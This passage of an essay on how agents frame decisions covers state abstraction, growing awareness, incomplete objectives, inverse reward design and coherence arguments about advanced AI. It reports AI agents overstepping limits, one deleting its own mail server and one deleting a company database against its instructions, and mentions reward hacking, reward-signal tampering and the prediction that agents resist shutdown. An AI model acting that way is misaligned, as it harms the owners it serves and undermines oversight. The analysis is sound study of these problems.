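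People also have to choose how much detail to take in. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, had 70 people work out how a set of flasks affected one another. At each step they chose coarse, medium or fine readings, and the finer readings contained more noise. They chose medium 43 per cent of the time, fine 38 per cent and coarse 19 per cent, and they shifted towards medium over the four tasks. Choosing medium more often was weakly correlated with reaching more goals, and choosing fine more often with reaching fewer, but these correlations don't show that the choice of detail caused the difference.

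Observers can also use the formula. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a person's behaviour to infer what she tends to ignore. An observer who assumed that she noticed everything might attribute the same behaviour to strange preferences.

### Which distinctions a learning system can drop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, so that it learns what each action is worth in each state. State abstraction means treating several states as one to make learning easier. For example, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a dish-washing task in which the program can ignore the wallpaper. The other details it can ignore depend on what it has to get right. In the table below, leaving an item dirty is always worth 0.

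| State | Value of washing |
|---|---|
| Plate, blue wallpaper | 8 at once |
| Plate, green wallpaper | 8 at once |
| Glass | 5 at once, 3 more when it dries |
| Greasy pan | 5 at once |

The strictest standard here is bisimulation. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), it allows a program to merge states s and s′ only if, for every action a and every group C of merged states,

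r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

A strict standard for merging states requires that each action bring the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving into each group of states. Under this standard, a dish-washing robot with two plates, a glass and a pan can merge only the plates. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) also lists two looser standards. One merges states in which each action has the same long-run value, so the glass joins the plates. The other requires only that the states share a best action, so all four items become "something to wash". That is enough for a robot with time to wash everything, but if it has time for only one item, it needs to know that a plate is worth more than the pan.

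Even bisimulation protects the robot only while its goal stays the same, because the definition includes the rewards. Suppose the owner begins to care about the wallpaper. Steam from washing ruins green wallpaper, which loses 20 points, but doesn't harm blue, and half of all kitchens have green. A robot that can tell them apart washes the plate in blue kitchens, scoring 8, and leaves it in green ones, scoring 0, for an average of 4. For a robot that treats both kitchens as one state, washing averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (8 − 20) = −2, so it never washes and averages 0. More practice won't help unless it learns to distinguish the two wallpapers again.

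A change in behaviour can have the same effect. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of an endless chain of positions. Its method gives more weight to states the agent visits more often, so an agent that always moves right can treat the whole chain as a single state, but one that always moves left can't.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar standard for agents built on language models. It judges a shorter description by whether an unchanged agent does its tasks as well with it as with the original. The standard requires no model of the environment, but it covers only what the agent already does. Omitting which storage serves live customers is harmless if an agent only reads files, but becomes dangerous if the agent starts deleting them.

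An agent that plans ahead also needs a model of where its actions lead. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this model needs to be right only about value. The definition starts from a set of policies, which are rules for acting, and a set of functions that score states. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and scoring function in these sets, both give the same total for

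reward now + expected score of the next state

Migrating the database tonight leads to a result worth 100, 0 or −600, with an average of 78. A model in which it always leads to a result worth 78 is value equivalent for this choice, even though that result never occurs. Grimm thinks the principle of value equivalence explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without being given the rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that older methods, which build a model without regard to its use, may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

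Value-equivalent models have the same weakness as the robot's merged kitchens. Suppose the company buys insurance that pays the equivalent of 600 points for a lost backup. The value of migrating tonight rises by 0.02 × 600 = 12 points, from 78 to 90, so the agent should now go ahead. But its model doesn't include lost backups, so it still values migrating tonight at 78 and waits.

One remedy is to judge a distinction by several goals at once. Dai and colleagues score a candidate addition σ to a model M as

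V(σ) = q × Σ [p(g | M with σ) − p(g | M)] − λ × cost(σ)

where q is an estimate of how likely the addition is to be valid, p is how often the agent reaches goal g, and λ sets the weight of the cost. The sum runs over goals that are out of reach now but that the addition might unlock. Like Ho and colleagues' formula, the score is a gain in results minus a cost. In Dai and colleagues' system, a language model invents concepts for planning tasks and keeps those that earn a positive score when it tries them out. It built smaller libraries of concepts than rival systems, and they transferred better to new tasks. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, had earlier given an algorithm for carrying abstractions from one problem to another. But Dai and colleagues' score counts only the goals that the system tests, so the wallpaper would earn nothing until somebody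 thought of a goal that involved it.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

Sometimes an agent discovers a possibility it had never represented. Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, quotes an extreme case from Richard Price, who imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set and has no idea whether he will ever see it again. This person lacks the list of outcomes that agents have from the start in most theories of learning.

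In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for less extreme discoveries. When an agent discovers a new state, it reduces the probabilities of all the old states by the same proportion. If the old states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the agent assigns 0.2 to the new one, the old probabilities fall by a fifth to 0.48 and 0.32, and the first state is still one and a half times as likely as the second. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because if the agent later rules out the new state, updating by Bayes' rule restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

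The rule doesn't determine what probability to give the new state, and the agent's decision can depend on that probability. Suppose the database agent, using its first table, realises that maintenance could cut off tonight's migration, a result worth 0. If it gives maintenance a probability of p, migrating tonight is worth 90 × (1 − p), so it should wait for the certain 80 if p is more than one-ninth.

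Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, covers more kinds of discovery. A planner who is choosing a site for a nuclear power station may never have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without considering which direction it could come from. Dietrich derives three rules from six axioms:

- The probabilities of unaffected events keep their ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism.
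- The utilities of unaffected outcomes can shift or stretch, but the gaps between them keep their proportions. Utilities of 0, 80 and 100 could become 10, 50 and 60, since the middle outcome is still four-fifths of the way up.
- Enough probabilities never change at all, because they represent objective risks, such as those of a fair coin.

Karni and Vierø found that an agent needed to revise only its probabilities, but Dietrich shows that it generally needs to revise its utilities too. An agent that follows these rules won't reverse its preference between two old acts just because its list of states has grown, provided both acts have the same result in the new states.

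The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You have learned nothing new about what they did, but an affair now seems much less likely compared with their simply being good friends.

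The same thing can happen to the database agent. After the script passed five tests, the odds that it was sound were 288 to 1. The agent then realizes that the tests may have run on an empty copy of the database, where even a faulty script would pass every time. If it gives this possibility a probability of 0.5, the probability that a faulty script would have passed all five tests is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/32 = 0.516. The odds that the script is sound then fall to about 17 to 1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 288 to 1.

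A defender could apply the rule to the agent's beliefs before the tests, when the odds were 9 to 1, and then work through the evidence again. This gives the right answer, but only if the agent has kept a record of its evidence. The approach works less well for another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples. Someone is wondering whether a film will be a thriller or a comedy when it occurs to her that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner probably prefers easy dialogue, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. She changed her mind because of background knowledge that she had never had a reason to use. Keeping the old ratios therefore seems a sensible default when a discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities, but the agent has to judge whether it is.

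### When to give up a model

If a model predicts badly enough, an agent may do better to replace it than to add to it. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model and keeps another in reserve. Each round, the agent computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of everything observed so far under the reserve model divided by its probability under the current model. It switches to the reserve model when this ratio passes a threshold above 1.

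The rule could have corrected the agent that became almost certain a coin would land heads 80 per cent of the time when the true figure was 60. If the agent had kept a 60 per cent model in reserve, each toss would have multiplied the Bayes factor in favour of that model by about 1.11 on average. With a threshold of 20, the agent would have switched to it after about 29 tosses.

Ba proves that an agent can keep using some wrong models whatever rival it compares them with, even the true one. This happens when the agent can settle into behaviour whose results match the model's predictions exactly. An extremely pessimistic investor keeps his money out of the stock market and gets the safe return he expected, so the evidence never favours another model. An extremely optimistic investor, however, buys shares and gradually learns what they are worth. Considering more rivals doesn't always help,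 because with enough of them, one will fit the data better by chance, and the agent may abandon even the true model. Ba's remedy is to raise the threshold for switching models as the number of rivals grows.

All of Ba's models give some probability to everything that can happen. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) considers evidence that an agent's model had ruled out. A governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects this to get rid of the snakes and yield a utility of −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. But people breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the utility is −5. Bayes' rule can't revise his beliefs, because he had given this result a probability of zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent fallback beliefs for every possible surprise. The governor falls back on the true model and withdraws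 the bounty, but the theory doesn't explain how he would have found that model.

An agent can also keep changing its mind forever, like the monopolist whose sales at each price undermined its beliefs. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, each of which actually succeeds half the time. One of its two models gives right a 75 per cent chance of success and left 50 per cent, and the other reverses these figures. Choosing right therefore produces evidence for the model in which left is better, and choosing left produces evidence for the model in which right is better. The agent never discards either model because everything it sees is possible under both. It could escape this cycle by using Ba's rule with a third model in reserve that gives both options a 50 per cent chance.

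Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It values an act a as

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value of a according to its models)

where ξ(a) is the chance that the act will produce something its models can't explain and v* is a guess at what such a surprise would be worth. If the database agent gives migrating tonight a 10 per cent chance of a surprise worth −50, its value falls from 90 to 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 90 = 76, and the agent waits, assuming that a rehearsed migration holds no surprises. It doesn't need to have thought of the backup or the maintenance. But the theory gives no method for finding ξ or v*, and an agent that expected surprises to be pleasant would take more risks.

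These rules replace a model because of what it predicts. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, instead let models spread according to how well their users do, and find that a wrong model can then displace the correct one. This can happen when other agents respond to the behavior of the model's user. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one has a wrong model that makes it produce 6, and the other knows this, the other does best by producing 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18 and its rival 9. But if both firms have the wrong model, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

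### Choosing a description is itself a decision

The usual objection to this approach is that it leads to a regress, because each choice of frame seems to need an earlier one. If an agent has to decide how to describe its problem, that decision has its own acts (the possible descriptions), states and outcomes, which the agent also has to choose.

Ho and colleagues' formula scores plans in the real task, so an agent would need to know how each plan turns out before it could use the formula. Ho and colleagues found the best construals by trying every subset of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means planning through 128 versions of each maze. They present the result as a standard for judging people's plans and leave open how people reach it. Chen and colleagues call the implication paradoxical, because finding the best simplification takes more work than including everything. Jones's small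 world raised the same difficulty, because checking it meant thinking through the grand world.

Bayesian theory offers little help in choosing or revising a problem description. Lehner and Laskey (1993), in *Towards a theory of small worlds*, point out that the Bayesian axioms require all of an agent's beliefs to be coherent with one another. An agent that managed this would not need to construct or revise small worlds (simplified descriptions of a problem).

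Chen and colleagues reply that an agent can build its description while it plans, without comparing descriptions first. In the maze above, a just-in-time planner starts with no obstacles in mind and imagines walking straight across. It notices A just before reaching it, adds it, and tries the way over the top. It then notices B, adds it, and goes underneath. It ends up with A and B, the best construal, and never considers C. In simulations on 40 random mazes, this method gave the best balance of path length, computation and memory under most weightings of the three. Including every obstacle was better when computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly.

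The method works because the whole maze is visible and each obstacle affects only the squares around it, so looking one step ahead takes little effort and reveals the danger in time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simpler than most real scenes, and suggest that searches of memory could work in a similar way. An AI agent about to delete some storage may see no sign of the customers who depend on it, however carefully it looks at the next command.

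An agent can also draw on general knowledge to guess what matters. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a small model for each question. Given a story about a canoe race, for example, a language model lists what might affect the result and writes a short program that relates these factors by probabilities. Standard inference methods then calculate the answer. At each stage the language model proposes several candidates, and the system uses a score, often also from a language model, to choose which to keep. The system therefore estimates how useful a description will be without solving the full problem. In one experiment, other people added their own details to the stories, such as reasons to change a prediction. Across the experiments, the system matched human judgements better than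 a language model alone did. This is evidence that the system takes into account the same things people do, though people can overlook things too.

The regress can also end in a rule that the agent follows without calculating whether it is worth following. "Before deleting something, find out what else uses it" takes little effort to follow, and the agent doesn't need to know what it will find. The reason to follow such a rule is its past results, including the experience of whoever wrote it. This seems the best reply to the regress, because the fourth view doesn't require every choice of description to come from an expected-utility calculation. But the agent still has to recognise when a rule applies. If the agent at PocketOS saw the deletion only as a way to fix a credential problem, it may not have recognised that its instructions against destructive commands applied.

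## What goes wrong when outcomes are described too coarsely or too finely

An outcome space is too coarse when it assigns the same utility to results that matter differently to the people an agent works for. It is too fine when it separates results that nobody has a reason to value differently, because almost any behaviour then counts as consistent.

An AI agent in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) seems to have described outcomes too coarsely. It deleted its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner, and failed to realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. The agent apparently treated "the secret is safe" as a single outcome, whether or not its owner still had email. It could have asked the person whose secret it was to change a password instead.

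### Objectives that omit something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an omission like this does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot acts for her using a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

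Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units to divide between the speed, accuracy and privacy of a search service. The value of each is the square root of the amount spent on it. If the agent counts all three, it spends a third of the budget on each, for a total value of 3 × √(10/3) = 5.48. If its objective leaves out privacy, it spends 5 on speed and 5 on accuracy, and the total value falls to 2 × √5 = 4.47. This still scores higher on the agent's objective, because speed and accuracy together were worth only 3.65 under the equal split.

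Merging outcomes did no harm in Savage's small worlds as long as the merged outcome's utility was the right average of the original outcomes' utilities. No fixed average would be right here, because the agent's plan determines how much privacy is left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at the lowest possible level. If any privacy remained, the robot could convert it into speed and raise its score. The harm can be small. In the example it is only about one point, because privacy can't fall below zero.

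Their main theorem covers cases where it can fall much further. Suppose the agent can also sell customers' data. Each unit of privacy below zero lets the agent add one more unit of speed or accuracy, and takes one point away from the customers.

| Lowest possible privacy | Speed and accuracy | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 each | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| −10 | 10 each | 6.32 | −3.68 |
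| −90 | 50 each | 14.14 | −75.86 |

The theorem requires that, for any level of true value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The proof starts with a level of true value, such as −50. Among the possible states worth at least −50, one has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can trade some privacy for speed, which raises the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every state worth −50 or more, so it must be worth less than −50. A robot that keeps pushing its proxy score towards the maximum will eventually pass this point. The same argument works for −500, provided that privacy can fall far enough.

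When an objective leaves out things its designers value, the harm can appear late. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content, and its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, true value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, true value rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. Designers who checked the results at that point would have approved of the objective. True value then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement have reached 7.07 each and the other two have dropped to zero.

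The theorem applies to an incomplete objective only if the robot optimises it without limit and the omitted attribute competes with the ones it includes. The database agent chose between two dates, and overlooking a 50-point loss of customer trust didn't change its choice. An agent with thousands of possible plans is more likely to find one that sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes help. The first is to stop the robot from altering the attributes its objective omits. Suppose the search service starts with 1 unit on speed, 3 on accuracy and 6 on privacy, which is worth 5.18. A robot that must leave privacy at 6 will put 2 units on each of the others, which raises the value to 5.28. The second change is to keep revising the objective. This guarantees little by itself, because a robot might give up a lot of privacy for a little speed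 before anyone can react. But the two changes together lead to the best possible result. In each round, the person tells the robot to trade off two attributes, the one where a little more would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and to leave the rest unchanged. From the same starting point, one round takes the service to 3.5, 3 and 3.5, worth 5.47, and further rounds approach 5.48.

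Both changes need somebody who knows about privacy. The person has to consider every attribute when she revises the objective, and the robot needs information about what it must leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that researchers have instead tried limiting a robot's overall effect on the world, but expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Misjudging what someone could have chosen

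An agent could infer what people value from their choices instead of taking a list of attributes from them. But what a choice shows about someone's values depends on the options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. The robot assumes that she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it, and concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

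The robot uses a standard formula for the probability that a person with values θ makes choice c:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r is how good a choice is according to θ, β is how reliably the person picks the best option, and the sum runs over all the options the robot thinks she had. Suppose β is 1 and the robot considers two hypotheses. If the shopper cares about quantity, the flashy packet is worth 1 to her and the plain one 2. If she cares about packaging, the values are reversed. If the robot assumes she considered both packets, it gives her purchase of the flashy one a probability of 0.27 under the quantity hypothesis and 0.73 under the packaging hypothesis. Ten such purchases shift the odds towards packaging by a factor of about 22,000. But if she only ever noticed the flashy packet, she would have bought it whatever her values, so the ten purchases are no evidence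 of what she cares about.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of the mistake in simulations. A simulated person demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava. The robot infers from the route how much she dislikes lava and delay, then plans its own. Regret is how much worse the robot does than it would have done with the right list of options.

| Options on the robot's list | Who has the best option | Average regret |
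|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and some others | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and some others | Only the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Only the robot's list | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. Sometimes it helped by making the robot more confident of something true. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In such a case, the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad. The robot's list leaves out the routes she rejected and includes shorter ones with less lava that she didn't have, so her choice looks like the worst available. The robot concludes that she wants to walk as far as possible through lava, when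 she wants the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes this reversal less likely. However, their choice sets were mostly random, and a long list doesn't prevent the milder mistake about the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. The database agent could make the same mistake. A manager who has always ordered migrations at once may never have heard of rehearsals. If the agent assumes she considered a rehearsal and rejected it, it will conclude that outages don't bother her.

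### When the old outcomes no longer exist

Even a correct utility function can stop working if the agent changes how it describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the agent can no longer use its utility function to judge which states are good.

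Dietrich's rules for growing awareness adjust the utilities of outcomes the agent still recognises, so they don't cover this case. De Blanc proposes translating the new states into the old ones with a function φ, which gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, his program looks for translations in both directions that bring the two models' predictions about the agent's observations and the effects of its actions as close together as possible, as measured by relative entropy.

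His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places to stand, then discovers that there are five. The program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old interior places, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second place from the left, the same translation would have given the second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. Whether that is right is hard to judge without knowing why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

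The reason for a goal matters even more when an old outcome turns out to cover two different things. A company's agent might value "having a backup" and then learn that some backups sit on the same disk as the original. A translation based on structure could give both kinds the same utility, but the company wanted a backup in case the disk failed, so only a copy on another disk serves that purpose. De Blanc presents his method as a starting point, since it works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

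He also considers defining utility by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about the signal may tamper with it instead.

### Staying unsure of the objective

Since any objective may omit something, the agent could treat the one it gets as evidence of what people want rather than a complete statement of it. Hadfield-Menell had earlier helped develop such a method, described in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent assumes that its designer picked an objective that produced good behaviour in the setting she had in mind, then works out which true objectives would make her choice sensible. In a new setting, these objectives may give the same state different values, and the agent avoids states whose value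 it is very unsure of. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in experiments the method reduced reward hacking, in which programs score well by exploiting flaws in their objectives.

Suppose the designer of the search service tested it on invented data, so nobody's privacy was at stake. The objective "speed and accuracy" was then equally sensible whether or not she cared about privacy. If the agent starts by giving each possibility a probability of one-half, the test leaves both at one-half. With real customers, it maximises the average of the two objectives:

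√speed + √accuracy + ½√privacy

The agent allocates 4.44 to speed, 4.44 to accuracy and 1.11 to privacy. If the designer does care about privacy, the result is worth 5.27, so by allowing for that possibility the agent avoids about four-fifths of the loss from leaving privacy out. If the agent had put the chance that the designer cares about privacy at only 10 per cent, the result would have been worth 4.68.

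A more cautious agent can judge each plan by its worst value under any objective it considers possible. This works only with a suitable reference point. The objective that omits privacy always gives the lower total, so an agent that looks at the lowest total ignores privacy. If the agent instead measures gains and losses from an equal split of the budget, cutting privacy's share to zero gains 0.82 under the objective that omits privacy but loses 1.01 under the one that includes it, so the agent keeps the equal split.

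The method needs a list of possible objectives that includes the true one. Beyond that, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the agent has a starting probability for each objective and can feasibly estimate how the evidence changes it. But if no objective on the list includes privacy, the agent will give privacy no weight, even while it is uncertain about how to trade speed against accuracy. Evidence can't correct this because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, which was also the problem with the database agent's missing states.

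The agent also has to know which objectives its designer could have written down, which makes it vulnerable to the error Freedman and colleagues describe. If the test had put privacy at stake but the designer had no way to measure it, she would have left it out of the objective however much she cared about it. An agent that thought she could have included it would take the omission as a sign that privacy doesn't matter.

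Uncertainty therefore helps most with attributes that somebody has listed but not weighed. Broad categories, such as "some other effect on customers", let a list cover more, so the agent can be careful without identifying exactly what might go wrong. But if the categories are too broad, almost every plan affects one of them and the agent will hardly do anything.

### A tourist with circular preferences

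So far, describing outcomes in more detail has always helped. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives an example that also shows the danger of too much detail. Maurice is choosing a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly.

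These preferences are circular, so no utilities for the three holidays can fit them. In what decision theorists call a money pump, a travel agent could charge Maurice £10 each time to swap mountaineering for Rome, Rome for home, and home for mountaineering. He would end up with the holiday he started with and £30 less.

Maurice can reply that there are four outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering is shameful. The following utilities fit all three of his preferences:

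| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

The new description also changes what Maurice should do when he meets the travel agent. Once he has swapped mountaineering for Rome, staying at home would mean he had turned down mountaineering, so he should refuse the second swap. In this case the extra detail lets us predict something that could turn out false, because these utilities don't explain his behaviour if he pays for the swap anyway.

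Including what Maurice turned down in the description of his outcome also agrees with common practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors count any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her as part of an outcome, and what Maurice turned down matters to him.

It fits less well with Savage's constant acts. No act can produce "home, having turned down mountaineering" in a state where nobody offered Maurice mountaineering, just as no act could get Gaifman and Liu's traveller there by plane if the flight was cancelled. Maurice also never chooses between the two ways of staying at home, because what he turned down depends on what he was offered. No choice can therefore directly reveal his preference between them.

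### Outcomes as whole histories

If outcomes can include what someone turned down, they can include everything else that has happened too. Suppose each outcome is a complete history of what an agent observed and did. Take any rule of behaviour, however strange, that says what the agent does after each possible sequence of events. Now define a utility function:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history follows the rule, and 0 otherwise

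An agent that follows the rule gets 1 whatever the world does. No agent can get more, so this one maximises expected utility. (The utility has to apply to the history as a whole. If each correct action earned a point, an agent might break the rule once to live longer and earn more points later.)

The construction works for a robot that twitches at random, once someone has fixed what it does in each situation. It works for a Maurice who pays the travel agent £30, and for an agent that picks one disease programme when the wording mentions lives saved and the other when it mentions deaths. It would also make deleting PocketOS's database the best possible choice. If a theory counts all these choices as best, it gives us no grounds to criticise any of them. We can't use it to predict them either, because the utility function just restates what the agent does.

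Broome's limit is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if it is rational to care about cowardice. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the apple can't escape by claiming to value "an apple at noon" and "an apple at one o'clock" differently, unless the time gives her a reason to. (The same limit decides whether disappointment can excuse the choices in Allais's gambles.)

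One objection to Broome's limit is that consistency was supposed to be testable without judging what people want. With the limit, we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can tell whether someone is inconsistent. Broome accepts this, and uses it against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume who think preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent. He argues that without some limit on what people may rationally care about, the requirement to be consistent is empty.

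The philosopher James Dreier would rather ask the person whether she was distinguishing the outcomes when she chose. That respects her own view, but it depends on her answering honestly and accurately, and people often invent reasons afterwards.

Under a practical version of Broome's limit, an AI agent should distinguish two outcomes if its owner has a reason to prefer one of them. The database agent's outcome space would then include "backup lost" but not the exact second at which the migration finishes. It could also include some facts about history, such as whether the agent lied to get the job done. The rule doesn't cover cases where the owner's reasons are unclear or the outcome matters to other people.

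### Whether coherence predicts anything about advanced AI

The choice of outcomes is central to a dispute about how advanced AI systems will behave. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer, known as a coherence argument, is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none, as Maurice does if he pays for all three swaps. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, so they will look like expected-utility maximisers. Many who make this argument also predict that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

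Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the prediction doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function over histories. The randomly twitching robot does so without gathering any resources. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but argues it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

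Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Her essay for the research group AI Impacts illustrates his side with an airline that takes a passenger's money and could claim to have money-pumped her. The passenger isn't worried, because she cares about more than where she ends up. An AI system might likewise care about whole histories. But Grace thinks coherence arguments can count against behaviour even if they don't rule it out.

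If developers reward a system for later results, such as code that passes its tests, it will score badly if it goes round in circles, even if its behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to be fairly consistent about the results that training rewards. But it depends on how developers train their systems, which a theorem about consistency doesn't establish. Developers can also reward or penalise the way a system gets its results.

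johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, makes the assumption about outcomes openly. His agent moves through a world without chance, and its values concern only the state of the world at some final time. This rules out Shah's construction, because two histories with the same final state have the same value. Even so, Maurice's £30 counts as a loss only if he would rather have more money than less. Predictions about resources need a similar assumption about which final states the agent values.

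*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome. This is a strong restriction if an outcome is the final state of the world, but it excludes nothing if an outcome is a whole history, because the history contains all the agent's actions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid bad strategies. Savage's theorem, for instance, isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern bad strategies, but it assumes that the agent can compare all its options.

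Thornley thinks it might be impossible to represent an advanced agent's preferences by giving each outcome a single utility. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Single utilities can't represent this gap, because the egg and the album would need equal utilities, and she would then prefer the egg with the dollar.

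Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. It could trade the egg for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and then pick the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference between that and the album. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down, so after giving up the egg, it must take the album. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences aren't circular, and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, the policy protects it from every money pump of this kind without making it act against a preference.

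The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which an AI agent that starts each session afresh may not do. It also makes the agent's choice depend on history. An agent offered only the album and the poorer egg may take either, but if it has already turned down the better egg, it must take the album. Someone who counted "what I turned down" as part of the outcome could therefore describe this agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley's conclusion and the prediction he criticises both depend on leaving history out of the outcomes.

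Some critics reply that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some specific way if it avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour. Their broader definition seems fair, but it doesn't settle which kinds of consistency an advanced AI will have.

Avoiding every money pump may also not be worthwhile. An agent loses money only if somebody offers it the right series of trades, and checking all its preferences for consistency takes computation it could use elsewhere. A consistent agent can still fall for a fraud. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet many successful companies have such boards. Money pumps also don't support every axiom. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a catastrophe breaks the axiom of continuity, but nobody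 has found a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. These points suggest that competition pushes agents towards consistency where inconsistency causes large losses, but not necessarily in other cases.

The prediction that advanced agents will be dangerous assumes that they care mainly about future states of the world, that they can compare nearly all of those states, and that more resources would help them reach the ones they prefer. Shah's objection requires only that an agent could care about something other than future states. That possibility shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that such agents are likely.

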